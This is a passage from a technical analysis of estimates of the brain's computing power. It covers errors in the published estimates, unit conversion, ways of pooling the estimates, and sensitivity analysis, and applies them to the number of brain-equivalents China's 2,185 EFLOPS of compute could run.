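| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapses × firing rate, with firing decisions and learning | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 × 1 to 100 FLOPs | 1e13 to 1e17 | FLOPs |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Synapses × maximum firing rate | 8.6e10 neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs × 1,000 to 2,000 | 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 | FLOPs |
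| The same preprint, 2025 | Memory | 7.5e18 bytes used every 50 milliseconds | 6.2e18 | FLOPs |

### Errors in the originals and the lists

Published estimates don't always equal the product of their inputs, so it is worth redoing the multiplication before using one. Mead reports 1e16 operations per second, but Carlsmith noticed that his inputs, 1e16 synapses at ten pulses a second, give 1e17. The error is probably in the number of synapses, since most other counts are ten to a hundred times lower and 1e15 would give the total Mead reports. Bostrom's inputs give 2.5e17, which he reports as 1e17.

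The last entry in the roadmap's list, which has no named author, contains two larger errors. It uses a Hodgkin-Huxley model for each of 10,000 compartments per neuron and gets 1.2e18 FLOP/s by counting 1,200 FLOPs per compartment per second. But Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 is for one millisecond, so the total should be 1.2e21 FLOP/s. The entry also gives the memory requirement as 1.12e28 bits, but its inputs give 1.12e17. The two figures differ by a factor of exactly the number of neurons, so somebody seems to have multiplied by that number twice.

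The reviews also disagree about what earlier authors estimated. Paul Thagard counted protein molecules as processors, and Jack Tuszynski counted the states of microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom report Thagard's estimate as 1e23 FLOP/s and Tuszynski's as 1e28, while Carlsmith reports both as 1e21. Thagard's starting figure also looks wrong. Carlsmith quotes him as multiplying a billion by 100 billion and getting 1e17, but the product is 1e20.

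Tuszynski's estimate has more influence than it should, because it sets the top of AI Impacts' range of published estimates, 1e12 to 1e28. If Carlsmith's reading is right, the top falls to 1e25. Anyone citing either figure should check Tuszynski's own text.

### Converting the units

Fewer than half of the results in the table are in FLOP/s. To convert operations or calculations, the estimator has to decide how many FLOPs each one takes. Merkle's 1e16 synapse operations per second equal 1e16 FLOP/s if each operation takes one FLOP, and 1e18 FLOP/s if each takes 100, Carlsmith's upper figure. Sandberg and Bostrom count each of Kurzweil's calculations as one FLOP in their list.

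Instructions are also hard to convert to FLOPs. Sandberg and Bostrom compared instructions per second with FLOP/s across many computers and found that FLOPs per instruction varied by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec's estimate of 1e14 instructions per second therefore gives only a rough figure in FLOP/s, even if he was right about the retina. In a later article on the brain's energy use, Sandberg warned that a processor operation may not correspond to a FLOP.

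Bits per second measure a flow of information and cannot be converted to FLOP/s, because no fixed number of bits corresponds to a FLOP. In 1996, Robert Freitas estimated that the brain handles 1e14 bits per second, assumed 64-bit numbers, and arrived at about 1e12 FLOP/s. But his 1e14 bits per second were 1e14 spikes per second arriving at synapses, so counting one FLOP per spike would have given 1e14 FLOP/s.

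This rules out von Neumann's result and that of Martins and colleagues. Some estimates like these can still be converted to FLOP/s by starting from the step before the bits. Martins and colleagues first estimated 4.3e15 spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike, that gives 4.3e15 to 4.3e17 FLOP/s. Bostrom's estimate without its factor of 5 bits is 5e16 spikes per second. Von Neumann's result can't be converted this way because he counted only signals per neuron, not their arrival at synapses.

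### Separating tasks from emulation

Kurzweil's 2005 book estimates that doing what the brain does takes 1e14 to 1e15 calculations per second, and that simulating a particular person's brain, including their personality, takes up to 1e19. If a calculation is a FLOP, a writer can cite Kurzweil to say that China's 2,185 EFLOPS equals between 2.2 million and 22 million brains by the first estimate, or 220 by the second.

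Zanichelli and colleagues similarly distinguish simulation from emulation. In their terms, a simulation need only match the original system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

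Estimates for emulation and estimates for doing the brain's tasks therefore belong in separate lists.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

The roadmap is about emulation, and its estimates depend on how much of the biology the emulation includes. Sandberg and Bostrom define 11 levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum mechanics. For most of them they multiply the number of parts to keep track of by the FLOPs per part at each time step and the number of steps per second:

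| Level | What the model adds | Calculation | Published FLOP/s | Brains in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 × 1 × 100 | 1e15 | 2.2 million |
| 4 | Individual spikes | 1e15 × 10 × 1,000 | 1e18 | 2,200 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 1e15 × 1,000 × 10,000 | 1e22 | 0.2 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 1e18 × 1,000 × 10,000 | 1e25 | 0.0002 |
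| 9 | Location of protein complexes in the cell | 1e21 × 1,000 × 1e6 | 1e30 | 2e-9 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 1e25 × 1,000 × 1e15 | 1e43 | 2e-22 |

Levels 7 and 8, which add proteins and their states, come to 1e26 and 1e27. The two highest levels of abstraction and the quantum level have no estimate.

The roadmap's estimates range from 1e15 to 1e43. Some people who cite it give the highest estimate as 1e30, but that figure is for level 9, and 1e43 is for level 10. Estimates for a "molecular simulation" of the brain also differ. In a 2018 talk, Henry Markram put the requirement for a real-time molecular simulation at about 4e29 FLOP/s, and the roadmap's level 10 estimate is 25 trillion times higher.

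The inputs for level 4 multiply to 1e19, not the published 1e18, an inconsistency that Carlsmith points out. Using either 1e14 connections instead of 1e15 or one FLOP per update instead of ten would give the published figure, but the roadmap doesn't specify which was intended. Level 5 has a similar problem. Its 1,000 FLOPs are labelled as the compute needed for one millisecond, but the calculation applies them to every tenth of a millisecond. Following the label would lower the result to 1e21.

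These errors mattered little for the roadmap's purpose, which was to predict when emulation would become affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a factor of ten in compute would shift the date by only about five years. They called their numbers "quite debatable" and said that exact ones were unnecessary. But a tenfold error in the compute needed per brain causes a tenfold error in the number of brains that existing hardware could run. At level 4, China's hardware could run 2,200 emulations by the published figure and 220 by the corrected one.

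### The workshop's preferred band

The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The invited experts came from fields such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007). In an informal poll, the consensus was that emulating a brain would require levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might need levels 8 or 9.

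AI Impacts and Carlsmith both attach the roadmap's compute figures to this result, which makes the workshop's preferred band 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. But the participants were choosing a level of detail, not an amount of compute, so correcting the level 4 figure would raise the bottom of the band to 1e19 without any change in their views.

The band is also very wide. At the published figures, China's computing capacity could run anything from 2,200 emulated brains to one brain at about 1/4,600 of its normal speed. John Fiala, who proposed the system of levels, thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what makes one brain different from another. He thought level 6 or finer would probably be needed to capture everything ion channels and chemical signals contribute.

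Zanichelli and colleagues report that large clusters of graphics processors have since run simulations of simplified neurons approaching the scale of the human brain. They consider memory and the speed of connections between processors, rather than raw processing power, the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

### Estimates that share a method or an input

Carlsmith lists nine authors who multiplied the number of synapses in the brain by a firing rate, including Merkle, Mead, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Tegmark. Their results range from about 1e12 to 1e17 operations per second, mostly because they chose different values for the same two inputs. If they had all used Carlsmith's values, they would have got 1e13 to 1e15. As Carlsmith points out, if the basic approach is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

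The 2025 preprint *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* also belongs in this group. It proposes a new theory of the brain, in which neurons work in small spherical groups whose firing patterns store and process information, but it counts about one FLOP for each synapse when a neuron fires, as many earlier estimates do. Its result is high because it assumes that every neuron fires at the fastest rate physically possible for a cell, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula gives 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s, almost exactly his range for one FLOP per spike.

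The preprint's other estimate, 6.2e18 FLOP/s, is independent of the others but depends on the strange assumption that neurons can distinguish moments a Planck time apart (5.4e-44 seconds, the shortest time the authors consider physically meaningful). They use this assumption to calculate the brain's memory, getting 7.5e18 bytes if the groups of neurons are nested in layers and 8.2e15 bytes if not. They estimate computing power from only the larger number. The smaller one would give 7e15 FLOP/s, about 900 times less.

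Copying also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Merkle's article has two entries in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, which AI Impacts reprints, and Sandberg repeats its energy calculation in his later article. A later Future of Humanity Institute model, which generates scenarios for the development of brain emulation, uses the roadmap's levels and figures to set the compute requirement, so its output can't confirm those figures. Carlsmith reached his own range after reading most of the other estimates, so averaging it with them counts them twice.

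A standard formula shows how much dependence matters. Suppose *n* estimates each have an error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The standard deviation of their average is then:

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

If ten estimates are each uncertain by one order of magnitude and their errors are independent, the average is uncertain by only 0.32 orders of magnitude. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, the average is uncertain by 0.95 orders of magnitude, hardly better than a single estimate. Nobody has measured this correlation for brain-compute estimates, but it must be high for nine versions of the same multiplication.

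The simplest remedy is to combine the estimates within each group first and then combine the groups. Suppose ten synapse counts each give 1e16 and one functional estimate gives 1e14. Averaging the exponents of all eleven gives 6.6e15, or 330,000 brain-equivalents for China. Averaging the exponents of the two group estimates gives 1e15, or 2.2 million brain-equivalents.

### Averaging the numbers

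The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the *n*th root, which is the same as averaging their exponents. For 1e13, 1e15 and 1e17:

arithmetic mean = (1e13 + 1e15 + 1e17) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.4e16

geometric mean = (1e13 × 1e15 × 1e17)^(1/3) = 1e15

The arithmetic mean is almost exactly a third of the largest estimate, so lowering the smallest from 1e13 to 1e10 would make no visible difference to the mean. The geometric mean treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally wrong, which makes more sense when the estimates differ by factors rather than fixed amounts.

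The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether you average the per-brain estimates before dividing or average the resulting brain counts. Dividing China's compute by the geometric mean estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s per brain gives 2.2 million brain-equivalents, which is also the geometric mean of the three individual counts (220 million, 2.2 million and 22,000). With arithmetic means, dividing by the average estimate gives 65,000 brain-equivalents, but averaging the three counts gives 74 million.

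But a single estimate that doesn't belong can still distort the geometric mean. If somebody adds the roadmap's 1e43 to the three estimates above, the geometric mean jumps from 1e15 to 1e22, and the estimate for China falls from 2.2 million brains to a fifth of a brain. The median would rise only to 1e16.

The geometric mean of all sixteen estimates in the table is about 1e17, or 21,000 brains. This takes every row at face value, without sorting the estimates or adjusting for their different units, and uses the midpoint of the exponents for each range.

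Three fairly separate groups of estimates remain for the narrower question of how much compute would be enough to do the brain's tasks. Carlsmith's mechanistic range centres on 1e15, the scalings of Moravec's retina estimate on about 3e13, and Carlsmith's three cases for image recognition on about 2e15. Their geometric mean is about 4e14, which gives nearly 6 million brains. This mean excludes the supercomputer communication ratio and the network models of the retina because they are less independent of the mechanistic estimates. Including either would raise the estimate of compute per brain and lower the number of brains.

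### Pooling probability distributions

A single number doesn't show how sure its author is. If we instead have a probability distribution from each expert or method, there are two common ways to combine them. For two distributions, p₁ and p₂, we use weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result by a constant c so that the total probability is 1:

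p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

The two rules behave very differently when experts disagree. Imagine one camp that thinks simple models of neurons are good enough and puts the brain figure around 1e15, and another that thinks each neuron needs a large network and puts it around 1e21. Each camp's uncertainty is a bell curve on the exponent with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. With equal weights, the probabilities are:

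| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | First camp | Second camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 to 1e16 | 68% | almost 0 | 34% | 2% |
| 1e17 to 1e19 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| 1e20 to 1e22 | almost 0 | 68% | 34% | 2% |

The linear pool keeps both peaks, while the logarithmic pool replaces them with a single peak around 1e18, which both camps consider very unlikely. This peak is no wider than either camp's own.

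The linear pool is the better choice if one camp is right and the other is wrong. That fits the argument about neurons, in which simple models either work or don't. The logarithmic pool would be reasonable if the camps were taking noisy measurements of the same quantity and one happened to come out high and the other low. Another drawback of the logarithmic pool is that if any camp assigns zero probability to a range, the pool does too.

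Even the linear pool can mislead if a writer reduces it to one number. Its median here is 1e18, the same as the logarithmic pool's, and at that value China would have 2,200 brain-equivalents. But under the linear pool, there is only a 2% probability that the brain figure is within a factor of ten of 1e18. It would be more informative to report that China has about 2.2 million brain-equivalents if the first camp is right and about two if the second is.

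### Choosing the weights

The weights have to come from judgments about how good each method is. They can't be based on past accuracy, as forecasters' weights often are, because nobody knows the true brain figure. Carlsmith gives most weight to mechanistic estimates, less to functional ones and little to communication estimates, which he had not examined closely. He describes his conclusions as a subjective synthesis and gives no numerical weights, so readers can't check how far other weights would change the answer.

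The effect of a weight also depends on the pooling rule. Suppose the first camp gets 80% of the weight and the second gets 20%. The logarithmic pool has a median of 1.6e16, or about 140,000 brains for China, while the linear pool has a median of 2.1e15, or about a million brains. A distant minority can move the logarithmic pool a long way, but in the linear pool it adds a second peak and shifts the median only a little.

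Weights should go to groups first and to individual estimates second. Otherwise a method gains influence every time somebody publishes another version of it.

### When not to pool

Weighting the estimates differently doesn't help if they are estimates of different things. For example, one estimate might be 1e15 FLOP/s for doing the brain's tasks, and another 1e22 FLOP/s for emulating its electrical activity. Their geometric mean is 3e18 FLOP/s, which implies that China's hardware is equivalent to about 700 brains. That figure is wrong by a factor of thousands for both purposes, because the hardware could do the tasks of 2.2 million brains or run a fifth of an emulation. A writer should choose one of the two questions or answer each separately.

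Pooling can still make sense if the uncertainty is about the world rather than about which question to ask. Someone forecasting when machines will match human abilities might think there is a 10% chance that engineers will succeed only by emulating a brain in detail. That forecaster can use a linear pool with 10% of the weight on the emulation estimates, because the question is always how much compute the first successful machine will use.

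Upper bounds should also stay out of the average. Averaging Landauer's limit of 7e21 FLOP/s with an estimate of 1e15 would wrongly treat the limit as another estimate of the brain's compute. Anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the limit should instead remove all probability above it and rescale the rest.

### Mean and median brain counts

Dividing the machine figure M by the brain figure B gives the number of brains. Suppose B is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1e15 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If M is fixed at 2,185 EFLOPS, the number of brains is also lognormal, with a median of 2.2 million.

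The mean of a lognormal quantity is higher than its median. If the standard deviation is σ orders of magnitude:

mean ÷ median = exp((σ × ln 10)² ÷ 2)

For σ = 1, this is exp(2.65), or about 14. The mean number of brains is therefore 31 million. But the mean of B is also 14 times its median, so dividing M by that mean gives only 154,000 brains. Both answers use the same distribution and could be published as the "average", but they differ by a factor of 200.

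| Standard deviation of B | Mean ÷ median | Median brains | Mean brains | M ÷ mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 1.9 | 2.2 million | 4.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 order of magnitude | 14 | 2.2 million | 31 million | 154,000 |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 40,000 | 2.2 million | 88 billion | 54 |

Greater uncertainty about the brain's compute raises the mean estimate of brain equivalents. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the mean for China's computers would be 88 billion brains, roughly ten times the number of people alive.

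The mean is so high because of very unlikely cases. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, half of the 31 million comes from the 1% of the distribution in which a brain needs less than about 5e12 FLOP/s. A slightly thinner tail at that end would cut the mean sharply without noticeably changing the median.

The mean is still the right quantity when a gain or loss is proportional to the number of brain-equivalents, because the expected gain or loss then depends on the mean. The estimator must then justify the tail of the distribution as carefully as the centre. For describing how much hardware a country has, the median with a range is safer. Here the median is 2.2 million brain-equivalents, with an 80% chance that the number is between about 110,000 and 42 million.

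## Finding which inputs and modelling choices drive the result

The range of 110,000 to 42 million brains depends on the assumption that the brain figure is uncertain by one order of magnitude. Someone who builds the brain figure from inputs can calculate that uncertainty instead of assuming it, and can find which inputs cause it. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) use "uncertainty analysis" for working out how uncertain a result is, and "sensitivity analysis" for tracing the uncertainty to its sources. They found that modellers often confuse the two.

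Carlsmith's formula for synapses is simple enough to show each method by hand. It multiplies 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which synapse count and firing rate each span one order of magnitude and FLOPs per spike spans two. If each input is log-uniform, meaning that every exponent in its range is equally likely, the medians are 3.2e14 synapses, 0.32 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike, which multiply to 1e15 FLOP/s.

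### One input at a time

The simplest method moves one input from the bottom of its range to the top and leaves the others at their midpoints:

| Input varied | Range | Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brains in 2,185 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per spike | 1 to 100 | 1e14 to 1e16 | 220,000 to 22 million |
| Synapses | 1e14 to 1e15 | 3.2e14 to 3.2e15 | 690,000 to 6.9 million |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 3.2e14 to 3.2e15 | 690,000 to 6.9 million |

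A tornado chart has a horizontal bar for each input, with the widest at the top. Each bar shows how much the result changes when only that input varies, which makes the chart easy to read. It takes a few minutes to make.

But no row reaches 1e13 or 1e17 FLOP/s, because the brain estimate takes those values only when all three inputs are low or all three are high. The widest bar covers a factor of 100, while the formula's full range covers a factor of 10,000.

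*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof of how little varying one input at a time explores. With three inputs, the combinations of values fill a cube. Starting from the centre, this method can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point it reaches lies within a sphere that takes up about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere takes up 0.25% of the space of combinations.

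The method also assumes that an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. This is true for the logarithm of the brain figure, so the chart ranks the inputs correctly, but it is not true for the number of brains. Raising the synapse count from 1e14 to 1e15 lowers the number of brains by 197 million if the other two inputs are at their lowest, but by only 197,000 if they are at their highest.

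Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 34% varied one input at a time. They judged that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations properly. In medicine, researchers often ran a full simulation of the uncertainty but still ranked the inputs with a tornado chart.

### Varying everything at once

Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. For Carlsmith's formula, each row of a spreadsheet needs three random exponents: one between 14 and 15, one between −1 and 0, and one between 0 and 2. Their sum is the exponent of the brain-compute estimate. Sorting the rows by this sum and cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves a 90% interval.

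The median estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, with a 90% interval of about 7e13 to 1.4e16. China's 2,185 EFLOPS is therefore equivalent to 2.2 million brains at the median, with a 90% interval of about 150,000 to 31 million.

The formula can also be solved exactly, which provides a check on the simulation. For x between 0 and 1, the probability that the brain figure is below 10^(13 + x) is x³ ÷ 12. Setting this to 5% gives x = 0.84, so the 5th percentile is 7e13 FLOP/s. The extremes are very unlikely because they require three inputs to be near the ends of their ranges at once. The formula allows up to 220 million brains, but the probability of a count above 69 million is only 1%.

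*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much uncertainty single best guesses can hide when a formula multiplies uncertain factors. The paper examines the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven factors. It first gives an invented example in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion, or an average of 100 stars with intelligent life in a galaxy of 100 billion. The probability that no star has intelligent life is then 3.7e-44. Drawing the factors at random instead raises it to 21.45%.

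They also drew each factor at random from the values used in the published literature, multiplied the draws and repeated the process. The published totals span 11 orders of magnitude, while the recombined totals have a low tail that spans more than 30 orders of magnitude, because random draws can combine all the pessimistic values, which no single author had done.

The same exercise works for the brain. Merkle, Mead, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Sarpeshkar and Tegmark each chose a synapse count and a firing rate. Multiplying each author's own two numbers gives 1e15 to 1e17 spikes through synapses per second. Combining every count with every rate gives 1e14 to 2e18, which more than doubles the width of the range in orders of magnitude. But recombining can't correct a shared error. Five of the six assumed more than one spike per second, so the geometric mean of the combinations is 1e16, ten times the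 top of Carlsmith's range.

The result also depends on the shape of each input's distribution. If the inputs were uniform on an ordinary scale, their midpoints would be 5.5e14 synapses, 0.55 spikes per second and 50.5 FLOPs per spike. These multiply to 1.5e16 FLOP/s, which would give China 143,000 brain-equivalents instead of 2.2 million. Log-uniform is the more natural of the two assumptions for an estimator who knows only the order of magnitude.

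### Dividing up the variance

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how wide the uncertainty is but not which input is responsible. Variance-based methods divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to software for calculating them, define the first-order index of input *i* as:

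Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) ÷ V(y)

In this formula, y is the result, V is a variance and E is an average. The index is the share of the variance in y that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of input *i*. We can estimate the numerator by sorting the simulated results into narrow bins by the value of input *i*, averaging the results in each bin and taking the variance of those averages. An input with no direct effect has the same average in every bin, so its index is 0.

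For Carlsmith's formula, the logarithm of the result is a plain sum, so no simulation is needed. A uniform distribution of width *w* has a variance of w² ÷ 12:

| Input | Width (orders of magnitude) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Spikes per second | 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| FLOPs per spike | 2 | 4/12 | 2/3 |

The range for FLOPs per spike is twice as wide as the ranges for the other inputs and has four times the variance. This difference is useful for deciding what to research next. The 90% interval for the number of brains currently covers a factor of about 200. Knowing the exact synapse count would narrow that to about 130, while knowing the exact FLOPs per spike would narrow it to 23.

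The squaring means that one very uncertain input can outweigh all the others. In the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty about how often life begins spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. The next largest uncertainty, about how long civilisations last, spans 8.3. If both inputs were log-uniform, how often life begins would account for more than 99% of their combined variance, and better data on how long civilisations last would barely improve the estimate of the total.

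The inputs' shares of the variance also depend on the ranges chosen for them. Carlsmith's range for firing rate is 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, but some of his experts used rates up to 10. Extending the range to 10 widens it from one order of magnitude to two. Firing rate then accounts for 4/9 of the variance, the same as FLOPs per spike, and the median falls to 690,000 brains.

The machine figure can be a fourth input. If it is log-uniform between 437 and 2,400 EFLOPS, it accounts for about 8% of the variance, so it deserves attention, but much less than the brain figure. The lower bound assumes that chips run at 40% of their peak and are in use half the time, and the upper bound is Hu's total.

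First-order indices add up to 1 only if the inputs have separate, additive effects. When they interact, Puy and colleagues recommend also calculating the total-order index, which includes an input's interactions with all the others:

Tᵢ = E(V(y | all inputs except xᵢ)) ÷ V(y)

It measures how much the result still varies, on average, when everything except input *i* is known. The difference is large if the result is the number of brains itself instead of its logarithm:

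| Input | First-order, logarithm | First-order, number of brains | Total-order, number of brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 17% | 11% | 37% |
| Spikes per second | 17% | 11% | 37% |
| FLOPs per spike | 67% | 37% | 73% |

The shares in the third column add up to 59%, and the other 41% comes from interactions between inputs. The total-order shares add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it.

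Puy and colleagues warn that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when a distribution is very lopsided or has several peaks. The distribution of brain counts is very lopsided, so a few huge counts dominate its variance. The logarithm of the count avoids this problem and is the better scale for ranking inputs.

### Changing the model

All the calculations so far count compute at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith says that if this assumption is wrong, the compute required could rise by a few orders of magnitude. Sampling inputs to his formula cannot show this increase, because every run uses the same formula. Saltelli and colleagues point out that an analysis covers only the assumptions the modeller chooses to vary.

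Suppose the estimator instead counts every synapse at every one-millisecond step, with the same 1 to 100 FLOPs per update:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs = 1e17 to 1e20 FLOP/s

The median is about 3e18, or 690 brains for China. The formula no longer includes firing rate, and its lowest result equals the highest result from counting events.

To include both models in one analysis, the estimator gives each a probability and treats the choice as another input. If *p* is the probability of time-step counting, meaning the chance that something at the synapse really does need recalculating every millisecond, the variance that comes from the choice is:

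p × (1 − p) × (difference between the means)²

The mean exponents, 15 and 18.5, differ by 3.5. With p = 10%, the choice of model contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 3.5² = 1.10 to the variance. The average variance within the models is 0.49, so the choice accounts for about 70% of the total.

| Probability of time-step counting | Median number of brains | 90% interval | Share of variance from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
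| 0% | 2.2 million | 150,000 to 31 million | 0% |
| 10% | 1.7 million | 690 to 29 million | about 70% |
| 30% | 790,000 | 140 to 25 million | about 84% |

Giving the other model a 10% probability hardly changes the median, but it lowers the bottom of the interval by a factor of more than 200. An analyst who varied only the three inputs would have attributed two thirds of the uncertainty to FLOPs per spike and missed most of the total uncertainty.

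Variance can exaggerate the importance of an unlikely estimate. One estimate, based on a seven-layer network that imitates a single neuron, puts the whole brain at 2e21 FLOP/s. If that estimate has a 5% probability and event counting has the other 95%, the choice between them accounts for about 80% of the variance, but the median stays above 1.9 million brains.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choices that have options instead of numerical ranges. The method varies one decision at a time, measures the spread of the results, and summarises those spreads across all settings of the other decisions. It gives Sobol indices when the spread is measured by variance and the spreads are averaged. An analyst worried about the worst case can instead measure the range and take the maximum, and can give less plausible options less weight.

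Running the two brain models with each numerical input at either end of its range gives the method 16 results to compare. Switching from counting events to counting time steps multiplies the brain figure by 1,000 if neurons fire once per second and by 10,000 if they fire once every ten seconds. Moving FLOPs per spike from the low end of its range to the high end always multiplies the figure by 100. Firing rate makes a tenfold difference when counting events and none when counting time steps. Averaging over both models would therefore understate the importance of firing rate, so Rewolinski and colleagues restrict each comparison to settings where the choice being tested applies.

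Another option is to represent the modelling choice numerically. In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025) add adjustable terms to a model where its assumption may be wrong, and calculate one Sobol index for those terms as a group. The method doesn't need data to fit the terms, so it suits the brain-equivalent compute figure, which nobody can measure directly.

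They illustrate the danger of leaving such terms out with 100 noisy measurements of a slightly curved relationship. Fitting a straight line to these data gives wrong estimates of the slope and intercept with little uncertainty, and the line's 95% intervals fail to cover the measurements. The error grows outside the measured range, but the intervals don't widen to match. After the researchers added an adjustable curved term, the intervals covered the data.

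For the brain, the adjustable term could be the number of updates each synapse needs per second, which ranges from 0.1 if only spikes matter to 1,000 if every millisecond does. If that number is log-uniform, it accounts for 76% of the variance, FLOPs per update for 19% and synapses for 5%. The median is 3.2e16 FLOP/s per brain, or 69,000 brains. What matters most is the same as in the two-model analysis, but the median number of brains is much lower because the estimator no longer gives event counting a 90% probability.

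### Inputs that depend on each other

The variance shares also assume that the inputs are independent, but the brain's energy supply may link two of them, synapse count and firing rate. A spike uses energy at the synapses it reaches, so a brain with more synapses can sustain fewer spikes on the same energy supply. Carlsmith notes that 10,000 synapses per neuron might be incompatible with the higher firing rates, though he doesn't account for this in his range.

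If the logarithms of synapse count and firing rate have correlation *r*, the variance of their sum is:

1/12 + 1/12 + 2r/12

With r = 0, this is 2/12, as before. With r = −1, every increase in synapses comes with an equal proportional fall in firing rate, so the variance is zero. The brain would then have 1e14 spikes through synapses per second whatever its synapse count, and all the uncertainty would come from FLOPs per spike. The 90% interval would shrink to between 275,000 and 17 million brains.

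The true correlation is probably between these cases, because energy limits spiking but the brain need not always be at that limit. Ignoring the correlation makes the interval too wide, since the simulation then includes brains with both the most synapses and the highest firing rate, which might use more energy than a real brain has.

Ignoring dependence between inputs can also make the interval too narrow. If synaptic chemistry is too complicated for a simple model, both the FLOPs per update and the number of time steps needed are likely to go up. Treating the two as independent would understate the chance that brain-equivalent compute is very high.

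When inputs depend on each other, the variance can't be meaningfully divided among them individually. It is more practical to group them, as Portone and colleagues do with the parameters of one assumption. Synapse count and firing rate can be combined into a single input, spikes through synapses per second, with its own range. This group accounts for a third of the variance if the two inputs are independent and none if they are perfectly negatively correlated (r = −1).

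### How low the brain figure has to be

Threshold analysis starts from a claim and works back to the inputs that would make it true. Suppose a writer says that China has more brain-equivalents than a city of 22 million people has residents. The brain figure must then be below:

2.185e21 ÷ 2.2e7 ≈ 1e14 FLOP/s

In the event-counting model, the probability of that is 1³ ÷ 12, or about 1 in 12. Other claims come out very differently:

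| Claim about 2,185 EFLOPS | Brain figure must be below | Probability, event counting only | Probability with 10% on time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 brains | 2.2e16 | 98% | 88% |
| More than 1 million | 2.2e15 | 67% | 60% |
| More than 10 million | 2.2e14 | 19% | 17% |
| More than 22 million | 1e14 | 8% | 7% |
| More than 1.4 billion | 1.6e12 | 0% | 0% |

The method suits readers who want to judge a single claim without settling on a figure for the brain's compute. They only need to decide whether the true value is likely to be on the side of the threshold where the claim holds.

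A modest change in an input can greatly change the probability of a claim near the edge of the range. If every chip in use runs at 40% of its peak, the machine figure is 874 EFLOPS and the threshold for 22 million brains falls to 4e13 FLOP/s per brain. This reduces the median number of brains by a factor of only 2.5, but the probability of the 22 million claim drops from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 56.

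The zeros in the last row come from the hard limits of the ranges, which Carlsmith did not mean as strict bounds. A bell curve on the exponent with the same mean and variance would give the 1.4 billion claim a small positive probability, and would still give the 22 million claim about 8%.

### From orders of magnitude to years

A forecaster can use a brain figure to predict when hardware will reach some level. If capacity is C today and grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches a requirement of R after:

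years = log₁₀(R ÷ C) ÷ log₁₀(g)

Raising the requirement by one order of magnitude therefore delays the date by 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years. At growth of 4.2 times a year, close to the rate that CAICT reports for training compute, this is 1.6 years. The table also shows the delay from moving across the 90% interval of the event-counting model (2.3 orders) and from switching the median to time-step counting (3.5 orders):

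| Yearly growth | One order | Across the 90% interval | Switching to time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (implied by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008) | 5 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 2.46 times (China's capacity, year to September 2026) | 2.6 years | 5.9 years | 9 years |
| 4.2 times | 1.6 years | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |

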